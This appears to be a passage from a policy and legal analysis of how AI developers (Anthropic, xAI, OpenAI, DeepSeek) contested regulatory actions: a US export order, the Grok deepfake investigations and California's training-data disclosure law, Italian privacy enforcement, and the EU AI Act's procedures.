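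The appeal goes to the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security. In June that was Kessler, who would have been reviewing an order that his own bureau administered and his superior had signed. He would have had to decide within "a reasonable time", with no fixed deadline, and his decision would have been final within the department. The order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless he agreed to suspend it. He would have had to explain his decision in writing, so Anthropic would at least have received an official answer to its comparison with weaker models.

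The other route, given in Lutnick's letter, was to apply for a licence. The bureau's rules allow up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. The Defense Department, which Anthropic was suing, is one of the departments that can review applications.

Licences suit a company that knows its customers. Anthropic could have applied for a licence covering a list of Mythos 5 partners, but it could not have described each of Fable 5's users in an application. Applying would also have meant accepting, at least for the moment, that the order was valid. Lutnick's permission of 26 June for selected organisations had much the same effect as a licence for Mythos 5. It came after 14 days, so officials can evidently move faster than the rules require when they want to.

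### Could any of this have beaten 18 days?

Anthropic's own cases give a rough idea of how long a lawsuit would have taken. The other times come from the rules:

| Route | Likely time | Compared with the 18 days of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency restraining order | A few days | Faster, if a judge agreed |
| Preliminary injunction | 17 days from filing in California | About the same |
| Suspension by an appeals court | 28 days from request to refusal in Washington | Slower |
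| Final judgment | 171 days in California, 200 in Washington | Far slower |
| Appeal under Part 756 | No fixed limit | Unknown |
| Licence | Up to 90 days before a decision or referral | Probably slower |

If Anthropic had sued on the night of the order and the judge had moved as quickly as in the California case, an injunction would have come on 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls. If Anthropic had spent the weekend preparing and filed on Monday 15 June, the injunction would have come on 2 July, after Fable 5 was back. These dates are optimistic, because Anthropic had a stronger legal case in California.

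Only an emergency order was likely to be much quicker. To get one, Anthropic would have had to convince a judge within days that it would probably win, on claims that no court had applied to an AI model. The judge would also have had to weigh the company's lost sales against an official warning about foreign military intelligence. The D.C. Circuit had faced a similar choice in April and sided with the government.

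No one, including Anthropic, is known to have sued over the June order. Customers could have tried to sue, and a foreign engineer working in the United States would have had constitutional rights of their own, but the same exclusion in section 4821 would have applied to them. Protect Democracy's later lawsuit seeks records about the review framework and does not challenge the order.

Anthropic has not explained why it did not sue. It may have thought its claims too weak, or feared that a lawsuit would interrupt the talks. The Pentagon cases suggest that officials will negotiate with a company that is suing them, but Anthropic had more to lose in June, when it needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell its best model at all, than in March, when it could survive without the Pentagon's business. By the time a judge could have ruled on anything but an emergency request, the two sides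 were close to a settlement.

A lawsuit filed in June might have continued after the controls ended. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is no longer in force, but not if officials could easily repeat it. Lin relied on that exception in August, when the Pentagon argued that Anthropic no longer needed an injunction. Lutnick had reserved the right in writing to reimpose the licence requirement, so Anthropic could have asked a judge to rule before he did so. But Anthropic would have been fighting the department that was by then testing its next models.

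## xAI's disputes over Grok and California's disclosure law

Anthropic obeyed the Fable 5 order and never challenged it in court. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, was more openly hostile to officials in two disputes that ran through 2026. Regulators in several countries investigated sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the company's chatbot, and xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok replies to users' posts from its own account.

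### Undressed images and the first replies

In late December 2025, X users were asking Grok to alter photos of real people to show them undressed or in bikinis. Computer Weekly cites a study by the research group AI Forensics, which drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Some were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

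The earliest reply came from Grok's account, which said it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was "urgently fixing them" (Parkin, 2026, *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom over complaints*). Since a chatbot posted this, it is weak evidence of what the company's engineers were doing. Musk blamed users. Holyrood's *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* reports that he said anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also accused the British authorities of censorship, according to Computer Weekly. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports that journalists who asked for comment received, at first, only the words "legacy media lies".

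The company was more cooperative in private. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, says in the notice opening its investigation that it contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, and xAI replied the same day. According to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

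### What the company changed

Late on Thursday 8 January, Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images on X. The British prime minister's office objected that X was now charging for a feature that could make unlawful images, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Subscribers had given X their names and payment details, so the police could more easily trace them. But anyone could still make images without paying on Grok's separate app and website.

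X announced stricter limits on Wednesday 14 January. It would no longer let any user, including subscribers, edit images of real people through Grok's account to show them in revealing clothing. X would also "geoblock" such images, stopping users from generating them in places where they were illegal, DW reported. It promised to remove posts showing nonconsensual nudity or the sexual abuse of children, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

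These limits did not fully work. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted that several reports had found Grok still editing such images. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters later found Grok would produce sexualised images of people even when the user said the subject had not consented.

The company also restricted the standalone Grok service in January to stop people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes. It later blocked users with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images on the service, and stopped its companion chatbots, including Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. In an October update, Ofcom said both sets of changes followed its talks with the company.

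### Criticism, penalties or blocks

The order of events helps to show which kind of pressure mattered:

| Change | Pressure already in place | Pressure still to come |
|---|---|---|
| X limits its image tools to subscribers, 8 January | Public criticism, Ofcom's deadline, ministers' warnings of fines or a block | National blocks, formal investigations |
| X restricts images of real people, 14 January | The same, plus blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia and Ofcom's formal investigation | Investigations by the European Commission and Britain's data protection regulator |
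| xAI restricts standalone Grok, January and later | The same, plus talks with Ofcom | Clear legal power for Ofcom to investigate images made there |

For about a week, public criticism led to no announced restriction, only a promise generated by the chatbot. The first restriction came three days after Ofcom's letter, while British ministers were warning that X could face heavy fines or even a block, as eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* reports. No country had yet imposed a block, so blocks can't explain that change. Blocks in two countries may help explain the stricter limits of 14 January, but by then Ofcom had also opened an investigation, and California announced one the same day. Three US senators were also pressing Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, which would have hurt the company far more than losing users in those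 two countries.

The January limits also suggest that X cared more about legal risk than embarrassment. A company worried mainly about its reputation would probably have blocked Grok from generating these images everywhere, but X did so only where the law forbade it. X did apply its photo-editing limit worldwide, either because it considered altering a real person's photo worse than making a new image or because it was responding to the criticism as well as the law.

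The threat of fines is a weaker explanation for xAI's restrictions on standalone Grok, because Ofcom had already said publicly that gaps in the law left it unable to investigate illegal images created with that service. xAI may have expected Parliament to close the gaps, or wanted Ofcom's goodwill in the case against X. Some parts of the law may also apply already, since Ofcom is still discussing the question with the company.

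X announced the limits on 14 January. If it had already promised them in its reply of 9 January, the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia probably did not cause them. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for the reply, citing an absolute exemption.

### The investigations since January

Three British and European investigations were still unresolved in early December:

| Authority | Opened | Main question | Position |
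|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Did X protect people in Britain from illegal content? | Open, with no provisional finding |
| European Commission | 26 January | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | Undecided |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator | 3 February | Did X and xAI handle personal data lawfully? | No outcome has come to light |

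Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. It must first send X a provisional finding with its evidence and let the company answer in full, a right Anthropic lacked over Fable 5. Ofcom has not yet issued a finding for X to rebut.

Ofcom has already narrowed its investigation into X, to the company's benefit. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that, in some circumstances, accounts that had not passed an age check could see pornography on X. The fault was not directly related to Grok. After X fixed it, Ofcom set aside its inquiry into several child protection duties to concentrate on illegal content. It made no finding on those duties and can return to them.

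The EU case falls under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risks "seem to have materialised", which gave X an early idea of how officials saw the evidence. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, which Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* places before the Grok investigation began.

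The ICO named both X's operating company and xAI (ICO, 2026), whereas Ofcom's formal case is against X alone. Data protection law may therefore reach the standalone Grok service more easily than the Online Safety Act does.

### xAI's case against California

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers whose generative AI systems are available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that this summary must address at least twelve topics, including the source of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work.

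xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment claim is that the law is too vague. The two main claims concern speech and property.

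xAI objects under the First Amendment to the state forcing it to speak. US courts usually distrust laws that compel speech, but they are more lenient when a law requires a business to state plain facts about its product. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court allowed required disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if they were reasonably related to preventing deception. xAI's claim is therefore stronger if a judge sees the summary as more than a factual label.

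In its Fifth Amendment claim, xAI argues that its choice of training data is a trade secret, and therefore property the state can't take without compensation. It said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property, but it also held that a company has little claim if it hands over information knowing that the government may publish it.

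California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public, according to Weld (2026) in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign page supporting the state, objects that xAI is claiming ownership of facts about material it took from other people. This objection is weakened by the fact that a company can have a trade secret in which public sources it chose and how it combined them. The page also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply, which is more damaging to xAI's case. If direct competitors can publish a summary, xAI has to explain why its own would reveal so much more.

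On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove that the law violated its free-speech rights or was otherwise unconstitutional. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, says xAI had described its secrets too generally. For example, a competitor would learn almost nothing from a summary that mentions "public web pages and licensed photographs", but might benefit from the name of one obscure supplier. xAI had to show that the law required it to disclose information as valuable as that name. It could have asked to file the details under seal to avoid making them public.

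Jones Walker saw the law's retroactive reach as one point in xAI's favour. The law covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before Newsom signed it. A developer that assembled its data in 2023 could not have known that it would later have to describe that data. Under *Monsanto*, that makes the property claim stronger for older datasets than for new ones.

### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The state attracted several supporters. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined one brief with Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, also backed California. In Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency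 Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argued that states need "substantial leeway" to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Its support was notable because free-speech groups often oppose laws that compel speech, but it asked the court to uphold Bernal only on the First Amendment claim.

At the hearing on 18 November, the three judges appeared sceptical of xAI. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they pointed to recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Those decisions generally bind later panels of the same court, so xAI needs to show that training data is different. It could argue that a dataset, unlike a drug's price, may be close to a trade secret. That distinction helps its property claim more than its speech claim.

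*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The judges are deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, so even if xAI loses, it can still try to prove its claims before Bernal with a better description of what it stands to lose.

### Why disclosure affects assessment

AB 2013 does not ask California to test Grok or decide whether it is safe, so the lawsuit does not contest a government assessment. But officials and outside researchers often need to know how a developer built a model before they can judge it:

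- (i) The ICO is examining how xAI handled personal data. A statement that a dataset contains personal information, with its source, tells an investigator where to start.
- (ii) A lawsuit that Vergnolle cites accuses xAI of training Grok on child abuse images. No developer would volunteer that in a summary, but the source of the images and the developer's method of cleaning them would show an investigator which records to demand.
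- (iii) Collection dates can show whether a test's questions could have been in the training data, which was one possible reason for DeepSeek V4 Pro's higher scores on public benchmarks.

The summaries would often be too general to settle such questions. Popular AI points out that an illustrator might learn a dataset's source and collection dates, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Public information is more valuable to CAISI and UK AISI because, unlike a regulator with formal powers such as Ofcom, they can't demand more detail.

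In the EU, large platforms must assess and report their own risks each year, which leaves each company to decide what to disclose. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread on X as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. As part of its investigation, the Commission is also examining whether X broke the rules by adding Grok's features without first sending the Commission a special risk report.

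### xAI's best case for resisting both

xAI could argue that users are responsible for the images because they choose the photo and write the prompt, and that many lawful tools can produce illegal pictures. Musk's position treats Grok as if it only uploaded what users gave it. The weakness of that position is that Grok made the images and its account posted them on a platform the same company owned. The British law also gives platforms their own duties, whatever the user has done.

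xAI has a better argument about geography. Countries set different limits on sexual images, and a worldwide ban would let the strictest of them decide for everybody. Ofcom accepts part of this. Its January notice said the British law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see, so the geoblock is a reasonable way to obey it. However, this doesn't excuse X for allowing the images in countries that already prohibited them.

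The company could also complain that ministers were talking about blocking X before Ofcom had opened an investigation, which made a fair hearing look less likely. But there is little sign that Ofcom singled out Musk. By January it had investigated more than 90 platforms and fined an AI undressing site over its age checks.

In the California case, xAI's strongest point is that the state is demanding publication when a confidential filing might be enough. A regulator can examine training data without competitors learning about it. Confidential filing would address most of the concerns about assessment, but it would not meet the state's aim of informing the public, because users and artists can't act on a document that only officials may read.

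### What hostility and litigation achieved

Musk's attacks on officials didn't visibly slow any investigation. Ofcom opened its formal case a week after its first letter, and the ICO and the Commission followed within a month. He may have been addressing other audiences. Vergnolle says European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to weaken enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Accusing regulators of censorship supports that campaign. If the Commission drops the case or imposes a small penalty, its internal papers might show whether this pressure played a part. Vergnolle also links to a Le Monde report from March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. They had not proved it, but if they are right, he was not mainly trying to persuade regulators.

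xAI has gained nothing from legal argument so far either. AB 2013 took effect on schedule, and nine weeks after suing, the company failed to get the kind of temporary order that Anthropic won against the Pentagon in 17 days. Anthropic had posts by Trump and Hegseth as evidence of retaliation, while xAI was challenging a general law that applied equally to its competitors. Still, the lawsuit has forced California to justify the law in court, and an xAI victory would bind the state, which a public statement cannot do.

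xAI and X gained most from the changes they made after private talks. Ofcom called the January restrictions a "welcome development" and later narrowed its case when X repaired its age checks. X has used the same approach in a separate dispute over hate and terror content. In May it promised Ofcom that it would review users' reports within an average of 24 hours, and its first quarterly figures met that target. Ofcom is checking the figures against its own tests, and it still doubts that X removes enough of the illegal material.

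## OpenAI and DeepSeek before Italy's data protection authority

Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, restricted OpenAI's ChatGPT in March 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. OpenAI cut off its Italian users, made changes the Garante wanted and restored its service within a month. It later challenged a fine in court. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante blocked its service almost at once.

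The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It asked OpenAI and DeepSeek how they collected and used people's information. Its findings were about data protection, and it did not test the models for dangerous capabilities, as CAISI later did with DeepSeek's.

### How ChatGPT left Italy and came back

On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante's president used an emergency procedure to restrict OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. The restriction would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

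The breach drew attention to ChatGPT, but the order was also based on other concerns. These included inaccurate statements in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check on a service meant for people over 13, according to the Garante's later decision to fine the company, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

ChatGPT can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so the order in effect banned it from Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI blocked Italian users and told the Garante it was ready to cooperate immediately.

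On 11 April, within two weeks of its first order, the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI carried out a written list of measures. The Garante's press release *ChatGPT* set a deadline of 30 April for most of them. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media. Anthropic never got a comparable public list of conditions during the suspension of Fable 5.

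ChatGPT returned on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave EU citizens a new form for keeping their data out of training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) adds that OpenAI introduced an age verification system. The Garante had made the return conditional on the measures it had set, so the quick return was mainly due to OpenAI's cooperation, though the company might have made some of these changes eventually anyway.

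The Cross-Border Data Forum article also says that pressure from European regulators helped persuade OpenAI to set up a European office. But OpenAI told the court in Rome that it had formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's order, so the order can't have prompted that step. It may still have given OpenAI a reason to move responsibility for European users to Ireland sooner. The Irish office later proved decisive in the court case.

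### The fine

Cooperation got the service back but did not end the investigation. In January 2024 the Garante notified OpenAI of the violations it suspected. OpenAI answered in writing in March and at a hearing in April, so it had a full right to be heard before the Garante decided on a penalty. On 2 November the Garante fined it €15 million, in a decision published the next month. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's appeal, lists five violations:

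- (i) OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante.
- (ii) It had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it began.
- (iii) Its privacy policy told people too little.
- (iv) It had no system for checking users' ages.
- (v) It had not carried out the media campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

The last finding suggests that OpenAI cooperated less fully once ChatGPT was available again in Italy. The campaign was due more than two weeks after the service returned, when the Garante had less leverage. As part of the penalty, the Garante ordered a new campaign lasting six months.

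OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*, which implies revenue of about €750,000. However, the GDPR ties its limits on fines to worldwide turnover, with good reason, since a company can collect data from a whole country while earning very little there. A stronger objection is that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company widely criticised for mass surveillance, had been fined only slightly more, at €20 million. The Cross-Border Data Forum article makes that comparison but still describes OpenAI's violations as hard to dispute.

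### Why a Rome court annulled it

OpenAI asked the court to annul the fine and the campaign, or at least to reduce the fine. It gave ten grounds, covering the Garante's authority, each violation and the size of the penalty. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that a bank or insurer guaranteed the full €15 million. Filing the appeal had automatically suspended the campaign. OpenAI could wait another year for judgment because ChatGPT was already back on the Italian market. Anthropic, by contrast, would have had to sue over Fable 5 while the model was still offline.

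On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision, on the first ground alone. She reasoned as follows:

- (i) When a company handles data across several EU countries, the GDPR puts one lead authority in charge of the case. That authority is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment.
- (ii) The GDPR does not spell out what happens if a company sets up that establishment during an investigation. A 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says the case should move to the new lead authority unless the first one has already made a final decision.
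- (iii) Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of the suspected violations and more than eight months before it imposed the fine.
- (iv) The Garante should therefore have sent the case to Ireland. None of the exceptions applied, such as the one for urgent provisional measures.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by February 2024. It had sent Ireland only the violations it considered continuing, relying on a line in the 2019 opinion that said such questions arise "mainly" with continuing violations. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also objected that under the Garante's approach, a court would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew which authority could investigate, and one case would be split between two regulators.

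*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, raises a serious objection to the judgment. It argues that Colla never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland can't, no authority can, and a developer could escape punishment for an unlawful launch by opening a European office afterwards. Colla's rule is simpler to apply because it depends on two dates. But she mainly relied on an opinion that she acknowledged was not a primary source of law, so a higher court could reasonably disagree.

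OpenAI welcomed the ruling and said it had always been committed to respecting users' privacy, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). The court did not rule on the other nine grounds, so it did not endorse that claim. It made each side pay its own legal costs, partly because the legal questions were new.

The Cross-Border Data Forum article reports that just after the ruling, the Garante could not yet assess whether to appeal because the court's reasoning was not available. No appeal had come to light by early December. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* listed the annulment as the last entry in its timeline as of 21 November 2026. An appeal would have had some chance of success. GALA's *Enel vs Garante case* reports that the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, reversed another Rome ruling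 that had annulled a €26.5 million privacy fine against an energy company.

### DeepSeek's denial of jurisdiction

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they got it, why they used it and where they stored it. It also asked about training and about data scraped from websites. Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform* reports that the companies had 20 days to answer.

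The Garante's blocking order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), summarises DeepSeek's reply of 29 January. DeepSeek said that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also said that the GDPR did not apply to its handling of data.

On 30 January, the Garante found that the app was indeed gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked in Italy and existing users could log in. New registrations were limited, but DeepSeek attributed this on its website to cyberattacks, not to a decision to leave Italy. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR.

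The Garante then found several violations. DeepSeek's reply had not explained how it used data, which the Garante treated as a failure to cooperate. DeepSeek's privacy policy was vague and available only in English. DeepSeek also stored users' data in China without the protections the GDPR requires, and it had not appointed a representative in the EU. The Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately and opened a fuller investigation. In its press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Garante called the companies' reply wholly insufficient.

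Because of DeepSeek's denial, the Garante had to judge the service largely from its website and privacy policy. If the company had a good explanation for storing data in China, it did not present it to the Garante.

DeepSeek's legal argument was weak but had some basis. The GDPR's introductory text says that a website's being accessible from the EU does not by itself show that a company is offering a service there. DeepSeek could have cited its English-only policy as evidence that it was not seeking Italian customers. But its app had been available in Italian app stores until that week, which is hard to reconcile with never having entered the market. Blocking its website in Italy as well would have made its promise to stay out more believable, though it would still have had to answer for the data it already held.

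DeepSeek had 60 days to challenge the order in court, but no challenge is publicly known. DeepSeek could have objected that the Garante called the restriction "definitive" while its investigation was still open. The Garante's first restriction on OpenAI had been provisional.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the restriction on DeepSeek was still in place in March 2026 and effectively excluded the service from Italy. In July, Garante (2026) opened its summary of the previous year's work with the case. The authority has not announced a result of the fuller investigation. About a dozen other European authorities are also investigating DeepSeek, each separately, because the company has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority.

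The Rome judgment may give DeepSeek a way to avoid fines. *Establish, Then Escape?* warns that the company could open an EU office shortly before an authority finished its case, and under Colla's reasoning any fine that followed would be invalid. The existing Italian block would be harder to remove that way, because the Garante had already ordered it. Opening an office would also mean accepting that European law applied, which DeepSeek refused to do in January 2025.

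### What each response gained

| | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Main legal concerns | Basis for training, information for users, accuracy, children, a data breach | Unanswered questions, a vague privacy policy, storage in China, no EU representative |
| Time allowed | 20 days to reply after the restriction, then until 30 April for most changes | 20 days to answer, but the order came after two |
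| Reply | Blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate | Withdrew its app and denied that EU law applied |
| Product changes | Clearer privacy information, a form to opt out of training, age checks | None known beyond removing the app |
| Time under restriction | About four weeks | More than 13 months by March 2026 |
| Penalty | €15 million, annulled | No fine known |

OpenAI also challenged the Garante's authority, but in court and after its service was back. It argued mainly that Ireland was the right regulator, whereas DeepSeek claimed that no European regulator had authority over it. OpenAI's narrower claim was easier to accept because a judge could agree without leaving Europeans unprotected, at least in principle. It is unclear whether Ireland will act, and by March 2026 no European authority besides the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

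OpenAI's third ground was closer to DeepSeek's position. It disputed the Garante's reasons for applying the GDPR to ChatGPT from its launch, under the same provision the Garante later used against DeepSeek. Colla did not rule on this ground. Evidently, a company can still contest a regulator's powers after cooperating with it, as OpenAI did.

DeepSeek may still have judged it worthwhile to deny that the GDPR applied to it. If it had answered fully, it would have disclosed to regulators across Europe how it gathered its training data, and accepting that the GDPR applied in Italy would have made that harder to deny elsewhere. It could reasonably have preferred to lose the Italian market. The Garante also can't easily collect a fine from a company with no office or representative in the EU. The block covers only the service DeepSeek runs, so Italians can still download its open-weight models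 and use them on their own computers without sending it any data.

### Other explanations for the difference

OpenAI's cooperation may explain why ChatGPT survived in Italy, and DeepSeek's defiance may explain why its service did not, but other differences between the companies could have produced much the same results.

OpenAI already had an Irish subsidiary when the Garante acted, and was evidently planning to stay in Europe. Its Italian revenue was tiny, but Spain, France, Poland and several German states soon opened investigations too, so a dispute with Italy could have endangered its access to much larger markets. DeepSeek had no European establishment to protect. It has not published its Italian revenue, but its quick withdrawal from the app stores suggests that Italy mattered little to it.

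The Garante's demands were also harder for DeepSeek to meet than for OpenAI. OpenAI could meet many of them with clearer notices, new forms and an age check, and none of the violations for which the Garante fined it concerned the country where it stored data. DeepSeek would have had to move its users' data or convince the Garante that data stored in China was safe. Cooperation might not have been enough, and DeepSeek's managers may have known that when they replied.

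But the lack of a European office does not by itself explain the speed of the block. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes the Garante's case against Character.AI, a US chatbot company that also had no EU office. The Garante opened that investigation in November 2024 and fined the company in July 2026, about 20 months later. It relied on the same GDPR provision, noting among other things that the service was available in Italian. The Garante blocked DeepSeek after two days. DeepSeek's refusal to answer probably explains part of the difference, because the Garante cited it in the order. The storage of data in China and the app's sudden popularity may explain the rest.

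## Challenging the European Commission under the AI Act

The Garante judged OpenAI and DeepSeek under privacy law, whereas the AI Act lets the European Commission judge the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act and its implementing rules give developers several rights that Anthropic lacked over Fable 5, but developers have used very few of them.

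Suppose a US developer with a yearly turnover of €40 billion is training a new model and plans to sell it in Europe. The article numbers below refer to the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, which the Commission publishes online article by article.

### Disputing the classification

The Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the potential to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, document its safety tests and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. *Recital 112*, part of the lawmakers' explanation reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they should know beforehand if a model will cross the threshold.

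Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notice, the developer can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. For example, it might submit tests showing that the model performs far worse than others trained with similar computing power. The developer carries the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. The article does not suspend the extra duties while the Commission considers the developer's arguments.

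The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only for reasons that have arisen since the designation. A developer that thinks the original designation was wrong would have to go to court. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol less than three months after GPT-5.6, so a developer might replace its model before it could ask for a reassessment.

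The right to reassessment covers models that the Commission designated, but its wording apparently excludes models that passed the computing threshold and whose developers failed to rebut the presumption.

### Information requests and testing

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer can argue that the Commission doesn't need the information, or ask for an extension before the deadline passes. The developer can't see the Commission's file at this stage.

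If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets its AI Office test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details. The Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It must specify the access it wants and the time limit.

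The Commission can also require the developer to disable logging of the testers' activity. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and training its next model to pass them, but it makes it harder for the developer to rebut a mistaken result.

The developer can object that an outside expert lacks independence, for instance because of a recent contract with a competitor. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the lack of independence, a standard that few objections are likely to meet.

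Before August, access depended on the developer's consent. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, said it took months for the EU to test Mythos after the US export control orders, and an EU official accepted that the same could happen again.

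The threat of a fine doesn't solve that problem if the US government has forbidden the hypothetical developer to share its model. The developer could ask for a low fine by arguing that it had no lawful way to comply, but the Act's article on fines has no exception for foreign orders.

### Restrictions, commitments and urgent orders

*Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to:

- (i) comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, respecting copyright and appointing an EU representative;
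- (ii) reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- (iii) restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

Only item (ii) mentions an evaluation, so under the wording the Commission could ask for a withdrawal without testing the model first. However, every measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and a developer could argue that withdrawing an untested model is neither.

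The developer can also settle by offering, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. It can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, the measures don't work or the risk changes significantly. Reopening requires a formal decision, whereas Lutnick set no procedure for reimposing the controls on Fable 5.

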